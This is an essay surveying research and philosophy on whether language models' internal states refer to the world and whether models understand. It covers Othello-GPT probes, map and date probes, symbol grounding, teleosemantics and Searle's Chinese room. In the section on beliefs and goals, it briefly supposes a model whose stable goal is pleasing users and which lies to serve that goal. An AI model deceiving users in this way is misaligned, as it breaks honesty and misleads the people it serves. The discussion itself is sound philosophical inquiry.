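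In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received each game only as a list of squares, without the board or the rules. Each square's name was an arbitrary token, so the names didn't show which squares were next to each other. In new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

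To check that the model hadn't memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that open with a disc on C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate rose only to 0.02%. *Representation in large language models* (2025) concludes that the model can't be using a look-up table, since the table would have no entries for the missing games.

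The researchers then looked for a representation of the board inside the model using a *probe*, a small program that learns to predict some fact from a network's internal states. The probe predicted whether each square was black, white or empty. Guessing "empty" every time would be wrong for 47% of squares. The best probe was wrong for 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this result to finding two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that exactly matches your current game.

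A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. So the researchers changed the model's internal states until the probe classified one square differently, and then let the model continue. Its predicted moves contained an average of 0.12 errors for the altered board, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked just as well on 1,000 boards that could never arise in a legal game, where it reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

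Linear probes had done poorly, with error rates above 20%. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes later work by Neel Nanda and colleagues that explains why. Othello-GPT records each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white, and a linear probe can easily read this. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. They report that all seven learned the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy, and that the features they learned were very similar.

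Othello-GPT is also a good case for the selection condition. It started with random parameters, and training rewarded only correct predictions. Since its predictions depend on its representation of the board, the obvious explanation for that representation is that it made those predictions more accurate.

Othello also shows why a token's history matters. The four possible opening moves are C5, D6, E3 and F4. Reflecting the board across one of its diagonals swaps C5 with E3 and D6 with F4 but leaves the starting position unchanged. It also turns every legal game into another legal game, so the rules can't determine whether the model's state for "E3" stands for E3 or C5, much as in Putnam's scrambled interpretations. A teleosemantic theory can appeal to the fact that the token came from a program that wrote "E3" when it placed a disc on E3.

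A list of Othello moves determines the position of every disc, whereas a news article leaves out most of what happened, and a model can often predict the article's next word without keeping track of events. The Othello result therefore shows that learning to predict text can produce internal states that track what the text is about, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Places and dates

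Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for representations of place and time in models trained on ordinary text. They gave Llama 2 models the names of 39,585 places around the world and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal states. They did the same for the years in which 37,539 historical figures died. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, probes on the largest model scored 0.91 for places and 0.84 for people when tested on names they hadn't been trained on. The score was much lower for places in New York City (0.36), many of which are obscure.

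Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that a probe could succeed even if the model contained no map. If the model recorded only which country a place was in, the probe could learn each country's position during its own training and put every place in the middle of its country. So they trained probes with one country left out at a time. The probes usually put places in the missing country in roughly the right position relative to other countries, but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents locations and not only countries.

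They also found single units in the network that respond to dates. They gave the model a prompt saying that a certain song, film or book "was written in 19", and fixing the activity of one such unit at different levels changed the decade the model predicted. The model therefore uses at least some of this information.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the experiment with simple word embeddings, averaging them for names of several words. Another version used embeddings made separately for each person or place on Wikipedia, so it didn't have to work out which Paris a name referred to. The table compares them on the names that all of them cover, with scores for latitude and longitude:

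| Representation | Score for places | Typical error | Score for year of death | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| averaged word embeddings (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| separate embeddings for each Wikipedia subject | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Much of the information about location is available from word associations. For example, places further east have embeddings closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while places further west have embeddings closer to the names of American universities. Llama 2 is clearly more precise, but most of its advantage over word embeddings comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Guessing the average position of places in each country would score about 0.96. Within a country, even Llama 2 orders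 places poorly. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every method did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places.

Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding can't distinguish a representation of the world from word associations, though the results don't show that language models lack world models. Word associations still carry information about where places are, so simple embeddings may also meet the information condition of teleosemantics. The difficult question for teleosemantics is whether training selected anything *for* carrying that information. British spellings might reveal a city's longitude as a side effect of something useful for another reason, just as the sound of a heartbeat reveals a patient's health.

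### Months and colours

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically how such structure can come from text. How often two months occur together in text, compared with chance, depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. January is to February roughly as June is to July. If the association between months depends only on this gap, the two most important coordinates of month t, with t running from 1 to 12, are

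(a cos(2πt/12), a sin(2πt/12))

where a is a constant. These points form a circle, with the months in order. Embeddings of the months from Wikipedia and from a language model both fit the prediction well.

The circle remained even when the researchers deleted all the data about months occurring together, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so the months still end up in order. The position of "December" reflects the seasons through hundreds of small associations, which makes it hard to dismiss as an accident of a few phrases.

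Similar structure appears in the embeddings that commercial models give their users. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, 2026) embedded US presidents' State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 and subtracted the embeddings of speeches at one end of the period from those at the other. Ranking speeches along the resulting direction in the embedding space put them in roughly chronological order.

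Colour is a harder case because it seems to depend so much on sight. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou and Kulmizev (2021) compared models' representations of colour words with a standard colour space in which distances match how different colours look to people. They found a significant correspondence, stronger for warm colours than for cool ones. Part of the difference between colours seems to come from how the words are used, such as in fixed phrases. Karkada and colleagues call a colour wheel in a text-only model "a form of perceptual grounding", which is misleading because a model can learn that orange lies between red and yellow without having any senses.

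A probe might recover a good map of a place that doesn't exist. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 study by Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh, which found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. On a teleosemantic theory, a state could acquire the function of carrying information about London but not about Mordor, though a state could still track what Tolkien wrote about Mordor.

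### Linking words to a scene

The map and calendar experiments start with words alone. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) examines how a model learns to connect words with a scene. Wu, Ma and colleagues used transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes about what was happening, such as a child taking a book from her mother. They gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so the two tokens for "book" had no more in common to the model than the tokens for "book" and "horse".

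They trained small models from scratch to predict the next token and then tested them on 100 common nouns. For example, a note might say that the child asked for a new book, after which the child says "I love this". The researchers measured how much the matching note helped the model predict the spoken word:

G = average of log [P(spoken word | matching note) / P(spoken word | different note)]

G is positive if the spoken word "book" is more likely when the scene contains a book than when it contains a toy. G rose during training for transformers and for Mamba-2, a newer kind of network, but hardly rose for the LSTM, an older kind that compresses all its earlier input into a running summary.

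In the transformers, the link depended on a few *attention heads*, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some heads in the middle layers carried information from "book" in the note to the position where the model predicted the spoken word. Switching these heads off made the correct word harder to predict, raising its surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62. Switching off the same number of other heads left it almost unchanged, at 4.76. The team found the same pattern when they replaced the notes with photographs, although the effect was smaller.

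Wu and colleagues argue that this goes beyond counting which tokens occur together. Early in training, G was higher for words whose two tokens often occurred together, but this relation later weakened while G kept rising. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because once a model has learned the link for most words, how often each pair occurs will explain less of the remaining difference in G between words, even if the model learned every link from such pairs.

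The larger limitation is that the notes are also text. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments can be seen as studies of "symbol binding", or how symbols connect with each other. Only the photographs come close to what Harnad meant by grounding. The study does show how a network can learn to use information about a scene when choosing a word, and when in training this ability develops, which is the kind of evidence needed to support a claim about selection.

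### New words for new things

Children also use what they know about objects to work out what new words mean. If a child sees a dog and an unfamiliar object and hears "look at the dax", they usually assume "dax" names the unfamiliar object, because the dog already has a name. Psychologists call this assumption *mutual exclusivity*. Cacioli (2026) tested whether a model could learn it from text alone in *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, using 45 small models trained on about four million words that adults had said to children.

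In the main test, a model reads "there is a ball and a cup. that is a ball. this is a" and has to continue the text. A learner who expects each thing to have its own name should find "ball" less likely and "cup" more likely. Instead, naming the ball made "ball" more likely in 85% to 100% of tests across nine combinations of model size and training length. The effect was weaker in models that were better at predicting text, but it never reversed.

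Cacioli also tried invented words. When the text mentioned one familiar and one new object, the models preferred an invented word to a familiar noun in 2.7 out of eight cases on average. When it mentioned only the new object, they did so in six out of eight. Mutual exclusivity depends on knowing that the other object already has a name, so the preference when only the new object is mentioned must have another cause. Cacioli explains that mentioning one invented word makes similar ones more likely.

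The training text helps explain these results. When adults name something for a child, they often repeat the name, as in "that's a ball, see the ball?" On average, the nine nouns Cacioli checked had a 36% chance of occurring again within three sentences, while only 0.06% of sentences contained two of them. A model trained on this text therefore makes better predictions if it expects nouns to repeat.

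Cacioli suggests that learners may need referents to develop mutual exclusivity, and notes that it has emerged in models trained on speech and images together. But the study can't show that text is insufficient in general, because its largest model had only 33.5 million parameters and the text contained very few contrasts of the relevant kind. The words "This is a" also leave open whether the speaker has moved on to the cup. A model trained on much more varied text could learn the pattern from stories and explanations of how children learn words. The failure does show that these models could predict children's language fairly well without keeping track of which object had which name.

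### Does a borrowed link count?

Cojocariu thinks teleosemantics doesn't apply to language models at all. The theory became credible by explaining animals without language, whose internal states helped them feed or flee. Training selects language models for producing adequate language, and whatever connects this selection to the world comes from the human raters. Cojocariu therefore sees the model's link to the world as inherited, unlike a frog's direct contact with a fly.

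Human judgement doesn't always break the link between internal states and the world. A police dog learns to find drugs because its handler rewards it, and something in its brain surely comes to represent their smell, though the dog has no use for drugs. But the dog smells the drugs directly, while a text-only chatbot gets both its evidence and its rewards through other people, so Cojocariu has identified a real difference. It is less clear that reference requires direct contact. Training with automatic checks also weakens the objection, because the reward then doesn't depend on a rater's opinion of each answer.

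Cojocariu also argues that no test conducted in language can distinguish real grounding from sufficiently powerful mastery of language. That is plausible for tests of a model's answers. In the Othello experiments, however, researchers examined and altered the model's internal states, which provided a kind of evidence that conversation can't.

In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, Wojciech Kryszak worries that their conditions for representation are too easy to meet. An ordinary industrial controller might meet them, since engineers also tune its settings until it behaves successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that some state of a temperature controller represents temperature, since they don't claim that representation requires a mind. But then showing that a chatbot has such states would be a more modest result than it first appears.

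### Identical models and present use

Søgaard's example of a pretrained model that fine-tuning leaves completely unchanged is also a problem for teleosemantics, because fine-tuning seems to give the model's states a function they lacked before, even though the states themselves have not changed.

Coelho Mollo and Millière could avoid this result. A pretrained model that already gave perfect answers would probably have acquired states that track the world while learning to predict text. On their more tentative argument, these states could already have the right function, so both models would represent the same things. But this reply doesn't cover a network whose parameters came from a random number generator and happened to match a trained model's. Teleosemantics implies that this accidental copy represents nothing, although it would answer every question the same way.

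*Doing without etiological functions* avoids the problem by basing functions on how people use a system now. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is its function, whatever its training rewarded. The function of each part of the network is whatever it does to help answer them, even if nobody knows how the part works. For example, ancient Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates. The paper argues that forming these plates was the minerals' function, although the Romans didn't know they existed. The theory can also explain error, because a state misrepresents the world when it fails to carry the information its role requires.

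The paper's main argument is that present use matters more to researchers who study the insides of models. They want to know why a chatbot gives wrong medical advice today, and a function left over from an earlier stage of training may not help them. That is a good reason to talk about functions in terms of present use, but it makes the theory a poor answer to Harnad. He asked how a system's symbols could have meaning that doesn't depend on other people, and a function that exists only because of users' intentions seems to depend entirely on them.

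The theory doesn't remove the oddity about identical models either. If one person uses a model to answer questions about history and another uses an exact copy to write fantasy novels, the same internal state might have different functions in the two copies because of differences in use rather than training.

### Does reference come one word at a time?

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* proposes that reference is a *profile*, a structured set of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences and social practices that together pick out a topic. Most of this debate instead treats reference as a single link between a word and a thing. Joo Yull Rhee, who wrote the paper, objects that nobody can inspect that link in another person's case. We judge that someone is referring to Paris from how they use the name, answer questions, accept corrections and tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas.

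A language model's profiles come only from language, while people's also include what they have seen and felt. The model's profiles are spread across many parameters, and the context determines which parts become active. Rhee concludes that language models may have a derivative form of reference that involves no understanding and differs from how humans refer.

Rhee's account fits the evidence better than the idea that each object has its own internal state. The position of "December" depends on hundreds of seasonal words, and information about where a city is can come from spelling, universities and neighbouring places. But something must make a profile represent one thing rather than another. Detail alone may not be enough, since the profile of Middle-earth may be as detailed as that of a real country. Rhee accepts that human practice connects a profile to its object, so the account explains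 how a model could store and use inherited reference more than it explains what makes reference possible.

If the internal state that carries information about Paris is spread across the network and overlaps with thousands of others, training may have selected the whole arrangement without selecting any part of it for carrying that information. This makes it less clear how to ask about function in a model.

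### Robots, agents and unfamiliar concepts

When Coelho Mollo and Millière wrote their first version in 2023, robots that used language models often had a separate system for movement. Newer models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and the π series from the company Physical Intelligence, train on images, language, and records of the robot's body positions and actions. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that training selects at least some of these models' states because those states help the robot choose actions that change the world in the intended way.

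This is much closer to Harnad's castaway, who learned which mushrooms to eat by acting and facing the consequences. It also reduces the doubt about whether a state tracks the world or people's opinions of it. If a robot misjudges where a cup is, it fails to grasp the cup whether or not a rater notices. A text-only model could still have referential grounding on their account, but the case for grounding in these robots needs fewer assumptions.

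AI agents often combine one or more language models with stored notes, search and the ability to run programs. If an agent writes down a customer's address and looks it up a week later, its language models may contain nothing about that customer in between. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the representation then belongs to the model, to one component or to the whole system. They suggest that different parts might acquire content through different histories.

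They also ask whether theories developed for animals are right for artificial networks. They think any replacement should still distinguish content from mere correlation, explain error, identify which states are representations, and help predict what happens when researchers change those states.

Even if a model's internal states represent the world, they may not represent it in human categories. Training rewards a model for predicting text and pleasing raters, and the features that help with this may not match any word we have. For example, researchers studying Othello-GPT first looked for representations of black and white discs, because people describe the board that way, and only later found that the model had divided the discs into "mine" and "yours".

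## What does understanding require beyond words that refer?

A frog's brain may represent flies, but no frog understands "flies spread disease". Someone who understands "the kettle is hot" can do more than refer to the kettle. They know that touching it would hurt, they keep a child away from it, and they can say how they know it is hot if someone doubts them. They also have a conscious experience when they take in the sentence. Philosophers have proposed each of these as a requirement for understanding, and a language model could have some without the others.

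### Understanding as an ability

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* starts from a common view among philosophers, that to understand something is to grasp how things connect, which helps people deal with new cases. It distinguishes three kinds of understanding in language models:

| Kind | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | recognising one thing under many descriptions | "the colored bridge in SF" is the Golden Gate Bridge |
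| State of the world | connecting concepts into facts and tracking changes | Michael Jordan is a basketball player |
| Principled | finding a rule behind many facts | a way to add any two numbers, instead of a list of sums |

Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The feature activated on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, and it reached its highest levels only for that bridge. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model what its physical form was, the model answered that it was the bridge. The feature therefore functions partly as a concept, since it responds to the same thing presented in different ways and affects what the model says.

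A small network that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2, illustrates the principled kind. Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that the network first memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on new ones. After much more training, it learned to place the numbers on a circle and add them by moving around it. This method worked for new sums too, and the network then lost the memorised answers.

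Success on a test doesn't always show an ability. Millière and Buckner (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, that a model can give right answers for the wrong reasons, for example because its training text contained similar questions. A model can also fail a test despite having the ability. People are more likely to accept a bad argument if they believe its conclusion, and language models make the same mistake. In one study, a model had a general mechanism for simple logical arguments, but its factual knowledge could override it. The same model may therefore use a general rule for one question and a shallow shortcut for the next, which makes it hard to say whether it understands a subject as a whole.

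### The Riemann hypothesis and the word "red"

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

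Claude couldn't have memorised this proof, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before, and a lucky guess would fail a check of every step. Alpöge and Claude worked together, so the result doesn't show what Claude can do alone. Still, if understanding is an ability, a system that can help find such a proof understands a good deal about numbers.

The checkers, by contrast, confirmed the proof without understanding anything, and mathematicians could be sure of the theorem before they understood why it was true. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a draft guide for human readers, appeared two days after the announcement. It was 265 pages long and still depended on thirteen hypotheses it didn't prove. Explaining the proof's main ideas, simplifying them and using them elsewhere would be better evidence of understanding than the 17 million lines alone.

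Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject for a language model. Almost everything there is to know about the word "prime" lies in its relations to other mathematical words, and understanding it doesn't require seeing or touching anything. But someone who understands "red" can usually pick out the red apples, and someone who understands "lift" can usually lift a cup. The proof requires no such abilities. It shows that a model can master a very demanding system of relations, which makes it more plausible that models have also mastered the relations between colour words, but it is no evidence that they can apply those words to anything.

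An older experiment, described by Goldstein and Levinstein, is more relevant to "red". Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, a few examples of reddish colours with the three numbers that specify each one on a screen. The model could then work out which numbers went with blue colours. The researchers also tried rotated versions of the colour space, to check that the model wasn't relying on memorised colour codes. A few connections between words and colours were enough for the model to make others, as with the pictures of crows and birds.

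Naming a colour from three numbers is not the same as seeing it. But people born blind understand much of what "red" means, so some understanding of the word doesn't require recognising the colour by sight. If understanding is a set of abilities, it comes in degrees and differs from word to word. For example, a model might understand "prime" better than most people but have a poorer understanding of "lift" than a toddler.

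### Beliefs and goals

If someone hears that the last train leaves at ten, wants to catch it, and arrives at eleven, they may not have understood. Understanding affects what people do through their beliefs and goals, so perhaps a system without these can't understand anything.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world, but that it is still an open question whether they have beliefs and desires. They consider two theories, *interpretationism* and *representationalism*. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour. Representationalism also requires the system to have internal states that represent things and play the right part in producing the behaviour.

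The best evidence that language models have beliefs and goals comes from AI agents that write software. They divide a task into steps, run tests, and change the plan when something fails. We can naturally describe such an agent as believing that a certain file contains a mistake and wanting to fix it. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that users set the agents' goals, that each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and that small changes in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour.

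The first two points seem weak. Employees often get their goals from someone else, and people who can't form new memories still understand what others say to them. Some AI agents also keep notes between sessions. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious problem and suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might create a separate agent, so the one that wants to beat you at chess today is not the one that wanted to write you a poem yesterday. Or a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say whatever serves it. Its contradictions would then be evidence that it lies, not that it lacks beliefs.

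Testing these replies requires a way to find out what a model believes. Millière and Buckner report that researchers trained probes to classify statements as true or false from a model's internal states, but the probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that often accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence.

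The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think we don't need to look inside a chatbot to tell whether it has beliefs and intentions. In Millière and Buckner's summary, they argue that chatbots plainly answer questions, and that answering a question requires beliefs and intentions. But people also say that an automatic door "knows" when to open. According to Searle, our tools are extensions of our purposes, so we naturally describe them as if they had purposes too. Chatbots give us far more reason to talk this way than doors do, but how we talk can't settle whether chatbots literally have beliefs and intentions.

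It is also unclear whether understanding requires goals. A reader can understand a novel without believing what it says or planning to do anything about it. They need to know what the world would be like if its sentences were true. This requires representations that work together, but it doesn't obviously require desires. Desires may matter more for moral status. On one view, a being can be harmed if its desires can go unsatisfied, though Goldstein and Levinstein add that consciousness may also be necessary.

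### Answering for what one says

The philosopher Robert Brandom discusses a parrot that says "that's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot applies the word correctly but doesn't understand it, because it can't conclude anything from its own remark, such as that the thing is coloured or isn't green. When a person says "that's red", they commit themselves to these conclusions, and others can ask them for reasons. Brandom calls this practice the game of giving and asking for reasons, and thinks only participants in it can assert anything.

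A text-only language model is almost the opposite of the parrot, because it can't see anything red but can draw the conclusions, give reasons and withdraw a claim when someone objects. It is less clear that the model commits itself to anything. Many philosophers think assertion has a norm, such as that people should assert only what they know, and a speaker who keeps breaking the norm loses other people's trust. A chatbot that gives someone the wrong train time may apologise and then give the next user the same wrong time. Any responsibility seems to fall on the company that runs it, or on the people who relied on it.

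Millière and Buckner raise a related doubt about conceptual role theory. The patterns a model learns from text might only simulate inferences, without the "normative force" of real ones. Paul Boghossian argues that a person infers a conclusion only if they take their premises to justify it. If he is right, a model that moves from one sentence to the next without taking the first to justify the second isn't reasoning. Many philosophers reject this condition as too demanding, because it would also exclude much of the reasoning that animals do and that people do unconsciously.

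A lower standard requires only that a concept can be used correctly or incorrectly. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* notes that, for some philosophers, it is enough that other people can assess the use. Language models meet this standard. The model that called itself a bridge, for example, was clearly wrong. But the parrot meets it too, since we can tell it is wrong if it calls a lemon red. Brandom's standard is stronger because it requires the speaker to accept responsibility for the claim.

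Small children are a problem for the stronger standard, because they understand many words before they can justify anything. Brandom could reply that children gradually become full participants as adults treat them as participants. But people could decide to treat chatbots that way too, and by that reasoning the chatbots would begin to understand without any change inside them. Harnad would call any meaning gained this way parasitic.

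### The systems reply and the robot reply

Searle thinks a program could pass every test of ability and still understand nothing, as in the Chinese room. According to the *systems reply*, the person in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of person, rules, scratch paper and stored symbols does. Searle answers that the person could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. He still wouldn't understand Chinese, and neither would the system, because it would be just a part of him.

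For a language model, the person in Searle's Chinese room corresponds to the chips that do the arithmetic, and the rules correspond to the model's parameters. Nobody thinks the chips understand English, so anyone who thinks a language model does needs some form of the systems reply. Searle's answer to that reply would require a person to memorise billions of numbers and do billions of multiplications for every token. Even if someone could, it wouldn't automatically follow that the system doesn't understand, because the system would be part of the person, and a part can have properties that the whole lacks, just as a heart can weigh 300 grams when the person weighs far more.

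Othello-GPT illustrates the gap in Searle's answer. Someone could do all the model's arithmetic by hand without knowing that the numbers had anything to do with a game, even though the numbers encode the state of the board. So the person's knowledge is a poor guide to what the system represents.

Searle's better objection is that the systems reply offers only the system's good answers as a reason to believe it understands. The two sides disagree about whether good answers are enough. He adds that we could also describe his stomach as processing information, and nobody thinks it understands anything. Research on the insides of models partly answers this, because it has found states that keep track of a game or a story, and a stomach has no such states. But Searle could accept this as evidence that models represent things and still deny that they understand them.

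The *robot reply* puts the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle first points out that this concedes his main claim, because it adds causal connections with the world to symbol manipulation. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's limbs. He doesn't know this and understands no more Chinese than before.

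The same reasoning applies to models that take images or control robots. A photograph reaches the model as numbers, and someone who did the arithmetic by hand might not know which numbers came from a camera. But if externalists are right, the model's states can still refer to things, just as Luke can refer to Peano despite his ignorance. When Searle answers that the system still doesn't understand, he again assumes that it understands only if the person inside does, so this argument depends on his answer to the systems reply.

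Searle also compares computer models of the mind with simulated rainstorms, which don't make anyone wet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes a view on which even a computer's calculations are only "as-if" calculations. But Claude and Alpöge's proof really does establish the Riemann hypothesis, so simulating some things produces the real thing. Understanding may be more like a proof if it is an ability, but more like rain if it is partly a feeling.

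### The feeling of understanding

Speech in a language you know sounds very different from speech in one you don't, even when both are equally clear. Harnad thinks this felt difference is part of understanding, so a robot without it could have fully grounded words and still not understand them. Searle also came to connect understanding closely with consciousness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that his 1980 argument doesn't directly support this connection. People who reject it can hold that a program might understand without being conscious, and that a robot might be as conscious as a dog but understand no language.

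The feeling of understanding is clearly not enough for understanding. Many people feel that they understand how a zip works until they try to explain it. Searle says in a footnote that understanding requires success as well as the right mental states. Understanding also doesn't always seem to come with a special feeling, since a driver can obey a road sign while thinking about dinner. Harnad could reply that the driver is still a conscious person. But he would then be claiming that only conscious beings can understand, which doesn't follow from the fact that understanding often feels like something to people.

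Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Some think consciousness depends on biology. Others think machines could be conscious, but that language models lack features that leading theories require, such as feedback loops and a "global workspace" that combines information from different parts of the system. Future systems could have these features. The public is less sceptical. In one survey, 67% of US adults attributed at least some consciousness to ChatGPT.

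If understanding requires consciousness, today's models probably understand nothing, even if they help to prove theorems. Their words and internal states could still refer to things, because grounding doesn't require consciousness. Under both externalism and teleosemantics, a system can refer to things without feeling anything.
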